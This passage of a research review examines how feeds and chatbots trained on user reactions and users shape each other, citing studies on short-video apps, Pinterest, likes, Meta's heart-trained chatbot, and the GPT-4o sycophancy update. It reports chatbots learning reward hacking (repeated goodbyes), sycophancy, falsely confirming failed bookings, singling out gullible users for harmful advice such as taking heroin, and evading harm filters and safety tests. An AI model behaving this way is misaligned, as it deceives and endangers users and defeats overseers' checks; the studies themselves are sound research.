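Unlike the chatbots in that trial, feeds on large video and social media apps keep adapting to their users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes one of China's largest short-video apps, which has more than 400 million daily users. Each day, a typical user receives about 400 videos and spends roughly 1.8 hours on the app. Each video fills the screen and starts automatically, so the user has to react to every one, if only by swiping it away.

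When the user needs more videos, the system picks several million candidates out of billions. It predicts how long the user would watch each one and whether they would like or share it, then combines these predictions into a score using weights that reflect the company's business goals. It sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos. The user's reactions update the list of numbers that represents their tastes, which affects the next scores.

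The typical user watches only about 120 of the 400 videos for five seconds or more. Most swipes bring up a video the user soon dismisses, but some bring up a good one, so the reward is intermittent.

People who post on such an app can also get rewards from other users. Suppose Priya watches cooking videos and sometimes posts her own.

| | When Priya watches | When Priya posts |
|---|---|---|
| What she receives | Videos she enjoys, some of the time | Likes, shares and comments |
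| Who supplies it | The ranking algorithm | Other users, though the algorithm affects how many of them see the post |
| What the system observes | How long she watches, what she likes and when she returns | How often she posts and how viewers react |
| What the company trains it to raise | Her watching, liking and sharing, and sometimes her return visits | The same reactions among her viewers |
| What she may learn | To open the app and keep swiping | To post more often, or to post what earns likes |

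### What large platforms train for

Outsiders can't see exactly what a feed maximises, but some companies publish papers about their methods. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) explain how Pinterest, an app for finding and saving pictures, trains its rankings to bring people back. Return visits are hard to train on directly because they come late and it is unclear which earlier recommendation led to them.

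The researchers therefore looked for behaviour within a visit that predicts later visits. They studied people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them used it at least three days a week for the next two weeks. Saving pictures predicted this change, and so did following one picture to a string of related ones, which the researchers call a "rabbit hole". People who glanced at many topics were less likely to make this change, once the researchers allowed for how many pictures each person had seen.

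Pinterest now rewards recommendations for what people do afterwards. One of its rewards is

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where rᵢ is the value of what the person does i steps after the recommendation, such as saving or downloading a picture, and γ is a discount factor. Suppose a save is worth 1 and γ is 0.8. A picture of a kitchen that leads to one save two steps later and another five steps later earns 0.8 + 0.41 = 1.21. A myopic reward for saves would give it nothing, because nobody saved the kitchen itself.

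Pinterest also penalises pictures that people open and leave almost at once, and gives extra weight to engagement with topics unlike a person's earlier interests. The researchers tested each change on 1.5% of traffic for three to four weeks. The table shows the effect on time spent and on successful sessions, which are visits with at least one action such as a save, a search or a click.

| Reward | Successful sessions, core users | Successful sessions, other users | Time spent, core users | Time spent, other users |
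|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later engagement in the same visit | +0.24% | +0.48% | +0.09% | +0.10% |
| Penalty for abandoned pictures | +0.16% | +0.16% | +0.46% | +0.24% |
| Engagement with new topics | +0.10% | +0.10% | +0.16% | +0.11% |

The penalty first used a one-second threshold for everyone. Overall figures improved, but over a longer period engagement fell among people outside the core group, so the team gave them a shorter threshold. Pinterest was therefore choosing between versions by how people behaved over weeks, the kind of selection that Krueger and colleagues studied in toy learners.

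The reward for new topics favours a change in users' tastes, since the recommender receives it when someone takes up a topic outside their established interests. Many users would probably welcome such a change, but Wang and colleagues don't show that anyone's tastes changed.

*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning method at the Chinese company Kuaishou that values a recommendation partly by the lasting relationship it builds between a viewer and a creator. In a test on 20% of users in late 2024, the method raised daily use of the short-video feed by 0.083% and weekly retention by 0.021%. On a live-streaming feed, it raised revenue by 38.64%. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) presents a simpler method for a platform with hundreds of millions of users. This method favours items that people are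 likely to save and look at again.

These tests show that training for return visits brings slightly more people back, but they don't show why. A feed could do this by showing better pictures, learning what each person already liked, or strengthening a habit, and a count of weekly users would not distinguish between these causes.

### Likes from other users

A rat that often gets food for pressing a lever tends to press it faster, because it misses more food with each idle minute. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) tested whether likes affect posting in the same way. If they do, people should post again sooner when their recent posts have received more likes.

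The researchers analysed over a million posts by about 4,200 people, roughly half of them on Instagram and half on forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. On Instagram, people waited about 18% (some eight hours) less between posts when their estimated rate of reward was high than when it was low. On the forums, the difference ranged from 8% to 18%. A model in which people learned from likes fitted about 70% of the Instagram users better than one in which each person posted at their own steady rate.

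A holiday could produce some of this pattern by giving people more and better photos. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people posted memes for 25 minutes. The researchers controlled the likes, which seemed to come from other participants. Each person got 0 to 9 likes per post in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited about 11% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes.

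This nearly passes Skinner's test, because the researchers varied the consequence and the rate of posting changed with it. The session was too short to show whether posting would have died out without likes. People with many Instagram followers responded less to likes, perhaps because they had grown used to them.

Likes may affect what people post as well as how often. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues) analyzed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Half of these people had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's contentious nomination to the US Supreme Court, and half about a passenger dragged off a United Airlines plane. A program classified each tweet by whether it expressed moral outrage. When a person's outraged tweets got twice as many likes and shares as usual, that person expressed 2–3% more outrage the next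 day they tweeted.

The effect was small, and smaller still among people with a long history of tweeting and among those in politically extreme networks, where outrage was common anyway. The researchers suggest that people in such networks learn from what others post and so depend less on feedback. People who like expressing outrage may also seek out such networks, and researchers can't separate the two explanations with these data.

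Brady and colleagues then ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. When outrage earned more likes, they gradually chose it more often. When neutral tweets earned more, they learned to post those instead, so likes can also train people to express less outrage. Because the researchers gave participants an incentive to maximise likes, the experiments show that people can learn what earns likes, but not how much they would care about likes without that incentive.

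In all of this work the rewards came from other users, or from researchers posing as them. A ranking algorithm can still affect these rewards, because it influences how many people see a post. Suppose 2% of viewers like each of Priya's posts, whether she is calm or angry. If the algorithm shows a calm post to 200 people and an angry one to 1,000, she gets 4 likes for the calm post and 20 for the angry one. She could learn to post angrily even though her viewers don't prefer anger. Brady and colleagues raise this possibility, but neither they nor Lindström and colleagues measured how the platforms ranked posts, so their results concern how users train one another.

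### Habit and self-control

If an app rewards people for using it, their use should depend partly on how much they used it before. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested this with about 2,000 American adults who had Android phones. They recorded participants' use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, they offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from this use.

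The payments cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments ended, the paid group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. If today's use had no effect on tomorrow's, the difference should have vanished when the payments ended. In surveys, people predicted the lasting effect quite accurately. But they hardly cut back before the payments began, although doing so would have made the paid weeks easier.

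The researchers gave another randomly chosen group a tool for setting daily limits that they mostly couldn't override immediately. Although they weren't paid to use it, 78% set limits that restricted their use, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. This suggests that many people use these apps more than they would choose to in advance. Using a model of habit and self-control, the researchers estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of use. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, and the participants were volunteers in the early months of the coronavirus pandemic.

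The experiment with payments is the more useful one for studying mutual reinforcement. It shows that past use sustains future use, but not which reward is responsible, which could be messages from friends, likes or well-chosen videos. The feeds may also have contributed to the lasting effect. When someone uses an app little for three weeks, its recommender system has less recent data about them and might offer them worse videos when they return. The experiment can't distinguish the effect of a worse feed from that of a weaker habit.

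It also can't show which features of an app make it habit-forming, though courts have started to rule on such features. According to Brookings (2026), the March 2026 decision in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. *WatchLens* (2026) compares two designs on a small scale, using a pool of 1,000 short videos. People watched longer when the suggestions after each video resembled it than when the suggestions were varied. With varied suggestions, they went back to the main feed more often but left the platform at a similar rate.

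### Experiments on political attitudes

Many critics have claimed that recommender systems make people politically extreme, either by offering more of what they have already watched (a "filter bubble") or by recommending ever more extreme videos (a "rabbit hole").

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested both versions on a website that looked like YouTube, in four experiments with 8,883 people. In the first three experiments, people saw an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose each later video from four suggestions, drawn from YouTube's own recommendations. Three of the four suggestions took the same side as the last video for some people, and two did for others. People watched up to five videos, which took 23 minutes on average, and answered questions about the issue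 a week before and immediately after watching.

The slanted suggestions changed what people watched. Compared with people who got balanced suggestions, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Choosing at random would have produced a difference of about 12 points, so the change in what was suggested is enough to explain these shifts. The slanted suggestions also led one group of moderates to watch for about seven minutes longer and another for about five minutes less.

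Slanted suggestions hardly changed attitudes. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), nearly all the effects were indistinguishable from zero, and the two exceptions were 0.03 and 0.05. The experiments were large enough to detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04 reliably. Among moderates who got slanted suggestions, attitudes did shift slightly depending on which side the opening video took, so the method could detect a change in opinion.

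In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. Which series they watched made no detectable difference to their attitudes. The researchers also found that YouTube's own recommendations tended to lead from extreme videos to slightly more moderate ones. This counts against the rabbit-hole account, at least for the topics and period they studied.

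During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months instead of the usual algorithmic one. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. In another long experiment during the election, Nyhan and colleagues reduced what Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on their attitudes either.

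Together, these experiments make it unlikely that a few sessions, or even one election season, of slanted recommendations change the average person's politics much. They can't rule out effects that build up over years or that occur only in a small, easily influenced group. They also don't measure the effects of YouTube's recommendations before the company revised them in 2019. An experiment that changes the feed for a few people while their friends keep the usual one could also miss much of the effect if the changed opinions spread between friends.

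Finding no change in users' political attitudes is weaker evidence against influence incentives than it may seem. A feed rewarded for viewing time earns no extra reward by changing someone's opinion of the minimum wage unless the new opinion makes them watch more. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the recommender polarised its users because this made them click more. A real feed might earn more reward by getting people interested in celebrity gossip, which a survey about gun control wouldn't detect.

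The website that Liu and colleagues built didn't learn from its viewers, and its suggestions depended on the current video. The experiments could therefore test only how recommendations affect people, not what happens when a person's reactions repeatedly change the next recommendations.

### How users train their feeds

People sometimes train their feeds on purpose. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, they told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave a third no such information. The player picked songs at random for everyone, so differences between the groups had to come from what people had heard about the algorithm.

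People who thought that ratings mattered liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought that listening time mattered. The uninformed group averaged about halfway between the two. The ratings group may have rated more songs only because the researchers seemed to want them to. That explains the listening-time group's low figure less well, since nobody had told that group anything about ratings.

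The researchers had also told half of the participants at the start that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. These people rated 3.6 more songs than the others and skipped 3 more within the first five seconds, as if they were trying to give the algorithm more to learn from. If people were tailoring their signals carefully, information about how the algorithm learns should have mattered more to those who expected recommendations, but the study detected no such difference.

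When the researchers asked participants whether they did this on their own apps, about 47% gave answers that ChatGPT classified as a clear yes, though the share varied a lot between repeated classifications. One participant wanted more punk, so they gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated. Others avoided liking songs they enjoyed, in case similar ones filled their feeds, or used private browsing to keep a passing interest out of their history.

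Likes of this kind are messages, much like the biscuits people gave to virtual dogs, and they make engagement harder to interpret. Cen and colleagues point out that a new algorithm might attract more likes because people dislike its suggestions and are trying to correct them. The company could then keep the worse algorithm.

Deliberate training would become part of a reinforcement loop if people rated more songs because their earlier ratings had brought them better ones. The experiment couldn't test this, because the ratings never affected which songs people heard. Real users might keep rating if it improves their recommendations, or they might stop once the feed suits them, as Cobot's most active trainers may have done.

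Researchers can also study how a feed responds to its users by running audits, in which automated accounts watch videos according to a script and the researchers record what the system recommends. Liu and colleagues review several such audits of YouTube. Haroon and colleagues used 100,000 accounts and argued that YouTube directed right-wing users to ideologically extreme videos, but the recommendations became only slightly more extreme from one video to the next. Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave accounts the histories of real users. When accounts with an extremist history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations soon became moderate too.

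An automated account can't develop a taste or a habit, so these audits measure how the feed responds to viewing but not how it affects the viewer. Records of what real people watch suggest that recommendations only partly explain why people watch extreme videos. Chen and colleagues found that viewers of extreme channels on YouTube tended to subscribe to them, and an earlier study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that people often reached videos through links on other websites.

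### A sleep reminder that increased late-night viewing

In spring 2022, the Chinese short-video app ran a campaign against unhealthy late-night use. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the system added a small bonus to the scores of these clips for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The bonus ended for each user once one of the clips appeared in their feed. The other 90% kept the usual ranking.

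Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the campaign group with 100,000 from the control group. About 18% of the campaign group received a reminder, and so did 2% of the control group. In the week of the campaign, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. The increase in use lasted for several weeks after the campaign ended.

The researchers attribute this to the system's incomplete knowledge of what users like. Suppose Wei enjoys celebrity videos but the system underestimates how much. It rarely shows him any, so he has few chances to reveal his interest. The campaign then puts a celebrity video in his feed at 2 a.m., and he watches to the end. The system updates its estimate and offers him more celebrity videos, which keep him watching after the campaign is over. In support, the researchers report that celebrity content became more common in the campaign group's feeds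 and remained so after the bonus ended.

Unlike the experiments with random songs or fixed recommendations, this experiment covers both directions of influence. Random assignment changed what people saw, their reactions appear to have changed the feed, and people watched more with the changed feed. But the experiment does not demonstrate mutual reinforcement. Luo and colleagues conclude that the system discovered tastes people already had. If so, the system learned from Wei without changing what he wants.

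Wei may have learned something as well. If staying up brought him better videos than before, they could have reinforced his late-night viewing. He might also have formed a habit during the campaign week that would have lasted even if his feed hadn't changed, just as people paid to avoid their apps kept using them less after the payments stopped. The extra celebrity videos don't show which explanation is right, because anyone who watches more of them, for whatever reason, will probably be shown more.

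The company could have distinguished between these explanations by adding a third group that saw the reminders but whose reactions during the campaign never reached the ranking system. If this group had also kept watching more for weeks, habit would be the better explanation. If its viewing had returned to normal, the change in the feed would be the better explanation.

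## Chatbots trained on what users like

Unlike a video feed, which can only choose among existing videos, a chatbot writes its own replies, so training it on users' reactions can change its tone, its advice and how it ends a conversation. Meta and OpenAI have both trained chatbots on such reactions, and Meta has described its method in enough detail to follow.

### From a heart to a reward

Users of Meta's chatbot can hold a finger on a reply and pick a heart, which they do for about one reply in a thousand. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* found that people who gave hearts to a larger share of replies on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. A share ten percentage points higher went with 8% higher odds, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. But people who already like a chatbot will probably both give more hearts and come back more often,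 so this doesn't show that earning hearts brings anyone back.

A chatbot in training writes many replies that no user has seen, so the researchers needed a way to predict which ones users would give a heart. They collected a million replies from real conversations, chosen so that 10% had a heart, and trained a reward model to estimate the probability of a heart from the reply and up to ten earlier turns. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the reward model scores the first higher about 85% of the time. It predicts totals even better, with a correlation of 0.95 between its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot and the changes in hearts when real users tried those versions.

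The reward model also reflected flaws in users' judgment. It gave some proper refusals low scores because people seldom put a heart on a refusal, even when refusing is right, and it was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. The researchers therefore combined it with two other reward models trained on annotators' judgments, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The helpfulness model had a weight of 0.7 and the safety model 0.3 in every run, while the heart-based model had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. For each prompt the chatbot wrote four replies, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely.

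### Meta's live test

Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three resulting versions.

| | Hearts weighted 0 | Hearts weighted 0.1 | Hearts weighted 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 replies | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score (not from users) | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the lower weight and by 28% with the higher one. The larger rise is much more certain than the smaller one, which has a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to nearly 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person may send many.

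The researchers put the loss of helpfulness at 4% and 16%, based on the average scores that the helpfulness reward model gave to replies on a fixed set of prompts, not on the live test. The figures therefore show what annotators would probably have thought of the replies, not whether users found the chatbot less useful.

Replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but hardly changed in length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

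The rise in goodbyes is a case of reward hacking. People often tap a heart as they leave, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have a heart in the training data. Saying goodbye therefore raises the predicted chance of a heart without making the conversation better. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version that wasn't. The one with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish.

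This hack tends to cut conversations short, because Meta's chatbot earned part of its reward from something people do when they leave. The companion app in the simple model earned its reward when people stayed, so it learned to prolong conversations. Training on users' reactions therefore favours whatever goes with the chosen reaction, which may be hard to guess in advance and isn't always more use.

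The test shows that users' reactions changed the chatbot, but it leaves open whether the users changed too. They may have tapped more hearts because they saw more of the replies they had always rewarded. Meta could have checked whether they had also learned to tap more readily, or to confide in the chatbot more, by moving everyone to the same version afterwards and looking for remaining differences.

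### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, used simulated users because researchers can't ethically let a chatbot practise harmful advice on real people. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024 that had already had safety training. A second language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. After each round of conversations, training made the best-rated ones more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely, and the updated chatbot then began a new round.

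The researchers prepared about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as going back to drugs | To encourage the wish, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking a trip or a table | Good news, although the booking tool always failed | To confirm bookings that didn't exist, or to cast doubt on the plan |
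| Advice about a risky step | The user's good mood after taking the step | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

At the start, the chatbot behaved well except in some of its advice about risky steps. Within a few rounds it was behaving harmfully in all four settings, and it kept getting worse. In one conversation, a chef who had given up heroin after an overdose was nervous about a food critic's visit, and the chatbot recommended a small dose.

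The advice setting comes closest to an influence incentive. Users there were undecided, and if they took the risky step, such as skipping a dose of medication after a transplant, they enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot could thus get higher ratings by changing what people did. In therapy-like talk, users already wanted something harmful, and the chatbot only had to approve.

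### Singling out two users in a hundred

Most real users would presumably not reward a chatbot for recommending heroin, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with a mix of users. As few as 2% were susceptible to harmful encouragement, and the rest rewarded good advice. They also gave the chatbot a short profile of each user, like the notes some chatbots keep between sessions.

The chatbot learned to give harmful advice to the 2% of users who were gullible and good advice to almost everyone else. In one example, two versions of a chef called Mateo, who has shouted at his staff and snapped at his wife, send the same message. When the profile describes Mateo as independent, the chatbot praises him for facing the problem and suggests looking for the causes of his anger. When the profile describes him as gullible, the chatbot blames his family and staff and tells him to assert his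 dominance.

To see why such a small group matters, suppose the susceptible 2% rate harmful advice 9 and good advice 4, while everyone else rates harmful advice 2 and good advice 8.

| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Harmful advice for everyone | 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 9 = 2.14 |
| Good advice for everyone | 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 4 = 7.92 |
| Harmful advice for the 2% only | 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 9 = 8.02 |

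Targeting raises the average by only 0.1, but it has no downside elsewhere, so training doesn't discourage it. The good sense of the other 98% protects the minority only if the chatbot can't tell the two groups apart. In further experiments, where half the users were susceptible, it could often tell them apart without a revealing profile. Small differences in the first message were enough, as was a second message when the first contained no cues, though the chatbot sometimes had more trouble using these cues.

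### Safety training and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy-like conversations. But they improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, which made it look safer than it was.

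Those tests were in any case poor at detecting the bad behaviour. Chatbots that had learned to exploit every user often scored about the same as the original model. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the difference in scores disappeared. This is to be expected, because a standard test seldom includes the cues that trigger the behaviour.

The second remedy was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, filter out harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. The researchers tried a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, a five-point scale with a strict cut-off, and a version that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best.

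In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped confirming bookings that had failed, because the filter caught those conversations, but it learned to talk people out of booking instead. When the tool failed for someone who wanted a film festival pass but was worried about subtitles, the chatbot agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. This advice seems reasonable, so a judge who sees one conversation at a time has little reason to reject it.

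In therapy-like and political conversations, the filter detected most of the bad examples, but the chatbot still became harmful. It learned from borderline conversations that had passed the filter, and then became more harmful than in any of them.

### How realistic are the simulated users?

Some features of these experiments are artificial. Real booking tools don't fail every time, and risky steps don't reliably turn out well. Williams and colleagues acknowledge both points but reply that their users don't have to be typical, since a chatbot can learn to exploit a small minority. Some weaknesses are also common to all users. Nobody can see a booking fail in the background, so anyone might thank a chatbot for a false confirmation.

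This is a good defence of the booking results, but the therapy results depend more on the details of the simulation. Every simulated user rated every reply, whereas Meta's users react to about one reply in a thousand. Meta's training set had 100,000 replies with hearts. If 2% of users were susceptible and tapped hearts as often as anyone else, they would have supplied about 2,000 of these, spread across all the subjects people talk about. A reward model might not be able to learn what pleases this group in particular from so few examples. However, Meta's researchers found that hearts cluster in conversations where people bond with the chatbot, and lonely or impressionable users may well be more common there.

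There is some evidence that training on simulated people carries over to real ones. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained small models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that would persuade 20 simulated personalities. In the simulation, one trained model's sales pitches beat the original model's about 56% of the time. When real people compared the two, they preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (also 56%).

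Training usually made the messages less honest too, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. For the model that real people judged, the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. So few pitches were misleading that false claims can't explain most of the gain in sales. The human test covered only shopping, where mistakes do little harm, so we can't conclude from it whether people in distress would reward a chatbot for the same things that a language model playing a person in distress does.

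Research with human evaluators suggests the same conclusion. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human judgments taught models to convince people that wrong answers were right.

The simulated users could not change in a lasting way, because the researchers' instructions set what each would reward. Williams and colleagues call their finding "feedback gaming" rather than "tampering", which suggests deeper changes in what people want. The experiments therefore show how far a chatbot can adapt to its users' weaknesses, but not whether those weaknesses would grow.

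### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with real users, on a far larger scale. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model most people used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the several changes combined in the update, including fresher data, a different use of memory, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and the ratings probably added to the sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

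Users' reactions then also influenced the decision to release the update. Before the release, OpenAI compared the new version with the old one by giving it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The results of its standard tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong decision.

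A preference for agreeable answers could therefore count twice, once in the reward and once in the choice between versions. This is a practical counterpart to the selection effect that Krueger and colleagues found in toy learners. A check that relies on much the same signal as training can't easily catch a fault in that signal. Meta's researchers similarly suggest using predicted hearts to decide which versions to release, alongside checks on accuracy, helpfulness and safety.

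By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users like the model.

The episode is good evidence that user ratings can contribute to sycophancy in a widely used product. It is weaker evidence of how much they contributed, because OpenAI made several changes at once and hasn't published a comparison that removes only the ratings. It also provides little evidence about lasting effects on users, who had the new version for only a few days.

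In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help with flattery that people soon see through, but a reward that covers months can also create an incentive for the model to influence users.

### Flattering advice and the wish to return

The human side of the loop needs evidence of its own, namely that flattery brings people back.

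Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often eleven chatbots endorse what a user has done or plans to do. They report that the chatbots did so 49% more often than people, which, judging by the underlying numbers, seems to mean 49 percentage points.

- On general requests for advice, human answers endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the chatbots were 48 higher.
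- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the chatbots sided with the writer 51% of the time, against 0% for the readers.
- On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the chatbots endorsed 47%.

The figures 48, 51 and 47 are probably differences in percentage points, since they average about 49 and a 51% relative increase from zero is impossible. If so, the chatbots endorsed about 87% of the actions in the first group, more than twice the human rate. The eleven chatbots included GPT-4o and models from the Llama 3 family, which newer systems have since overtaken, so today's rates may differ.

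Cheng and colleagues then tested what such answers do to people. In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot set either to take their side or to disapprove. On a seven-point scale, people whose chatbot took their side felt about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and said they were 13% more likely to return with similar questions.

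Two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel, gave similar results. In one, the researchers told some participants that the advice came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery influenced their judgment just as much. In letters to the other party in the quarrel, 75% of those who had received disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering advice.

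Few participants seem to have noticed that the chatbot was taking sides. In a 2025 preprint of the same title, about 7% of those who used the flattering version wrote afterwards that it was objective or unbiased, as did 8% of those who used the disapproving one. People who don't recognise flattery can't correct for it when they rate an answer.

These experiments used random assignment and large samples, so they are strong evidence that flattering advice changes what people think after one conversation. They are weaker evidence for the two links needed to form a loop. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would return but didn't observe whether they did, and Skinner's test requires observing the behaviour itself. They also didn't train a chatbot on the ratings.

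The study also used a disapproving chatbot for comparison instead of a neutral one, because readers often took neutral answers as approval, so some of the 13% may reflect a dislike of criticism. First impressions can also fade, as they did for the warmer chatbots in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues.

Flattering advice could also bring people back by prolonging their problems. Suppose Dana has fallen out with her sister, and a chatbot assures her that she did nothing wrong. She gives the reply a thumbs-up and doesn't apologise. The quarrel drags on, so the next week she has more to ask about. This could happen even if she never came to like flattery more. Nobody has tested this, but researchers could do so by following people like those in the live experiment for a few months.

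### Which harms do users' ratings catch?

Real ratings show a similar preference, with an important exception. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated tools to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. The study looked for conversations that could distort people's beliefs, replace their moral judgments with the chatbot's, or lead them to act against their own values, for example by sending a partner messages exactly as the chatbot wrote them.

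Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But hundreds of millions of people use chatbots each week, so even that rate could affect many of them.

To study ratings, the researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds were more likely than average to have a thumbs-up. This held in every subject area.

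The ratings differed when there were signs that the harm had actually happened. People who had acted on the chatbot's words or adopted its judgments often said they regretted it, and they gave far fewer thumbs-up than average. People who had come to believe something false gave more than average. Users therefore seem to rate harmful responses poorly when they notice the harm and well when they don't. A chatbot trained on these ratings could learn not to write love letters that users regret sending, but still learn to confirm their false suspicions about neighbours.

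We should be careful with this result, because each rating applies to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more challenging one. Someone who asks a chatbot for reassurance may be easy to please in general. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning who got the flattering version, and they found the same preference.

Paid or expert judgment may not remove the problem either. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that its developers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On prompts written for the test, it sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with the greater risk of disempowering the user.

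The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. People and chatbots may have been reinforcing each other, with more validation drawing in more people who want it. People may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or better models may make fewer simple mistakes, so that complaints about mistakes take up less of the sample. The researchers could not separate these explanations, but they found that the rate also rose within risky subjects, so the increase was not just due to more conversations about those subjects.

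### Reliance on a chatbot

The same study describes people who seem to depend on Claude. In the severe cases, they consulted it about work, health, children and relationships dozens or hundreds of times in one conversation, and some asked whether to shower or eat first. Some worried about reaching their message limit. About a quarter of those with moderate or severe reliance appeared to have no functioning support from family, friends or professionals.

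This could result from a loop in which relief from indecision reinforces asking the chatbot, and each question makes the next decision harder to make alone. Equally, people may turn to a chatbot after their other support has collapsed. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether anyone's reliance had grown.

A randomised trial can help here because participants don't choose their chatbot. The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that attachment can grow while enjoyment falls, since people became sadder at parting even as the warmer versions lost appeal. A developer who trains on thumbs-up would reward enjoyment, while one who trains on return visits might reward attachment.

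### What developers disclosed in 2026

Outsiders can judge these risks only if they know which reactions a developer uses in training. Sharma and colleagues write that human feedback still plays "a central role" in the later stages of training, alongside artificial examples that developers generate from written principles. But they are describing the field in general, and they don't distinguish users' feedback from that of paid annotators. They say that training on thumbs-up ratings could create bad incentives, but they don't say whether Anthropic does it.

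*CharacterFlywheel*, Meta's account of its chat characters, is more specific. It identifies the reactions the company used and their role in training. Such details matter in practice. In Meta's earlier test with hearts, researchers saw repeated goodbyes at a weight of 0.3 but not at 0.1.

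## Do coercive cycles appear between people and AI systems?

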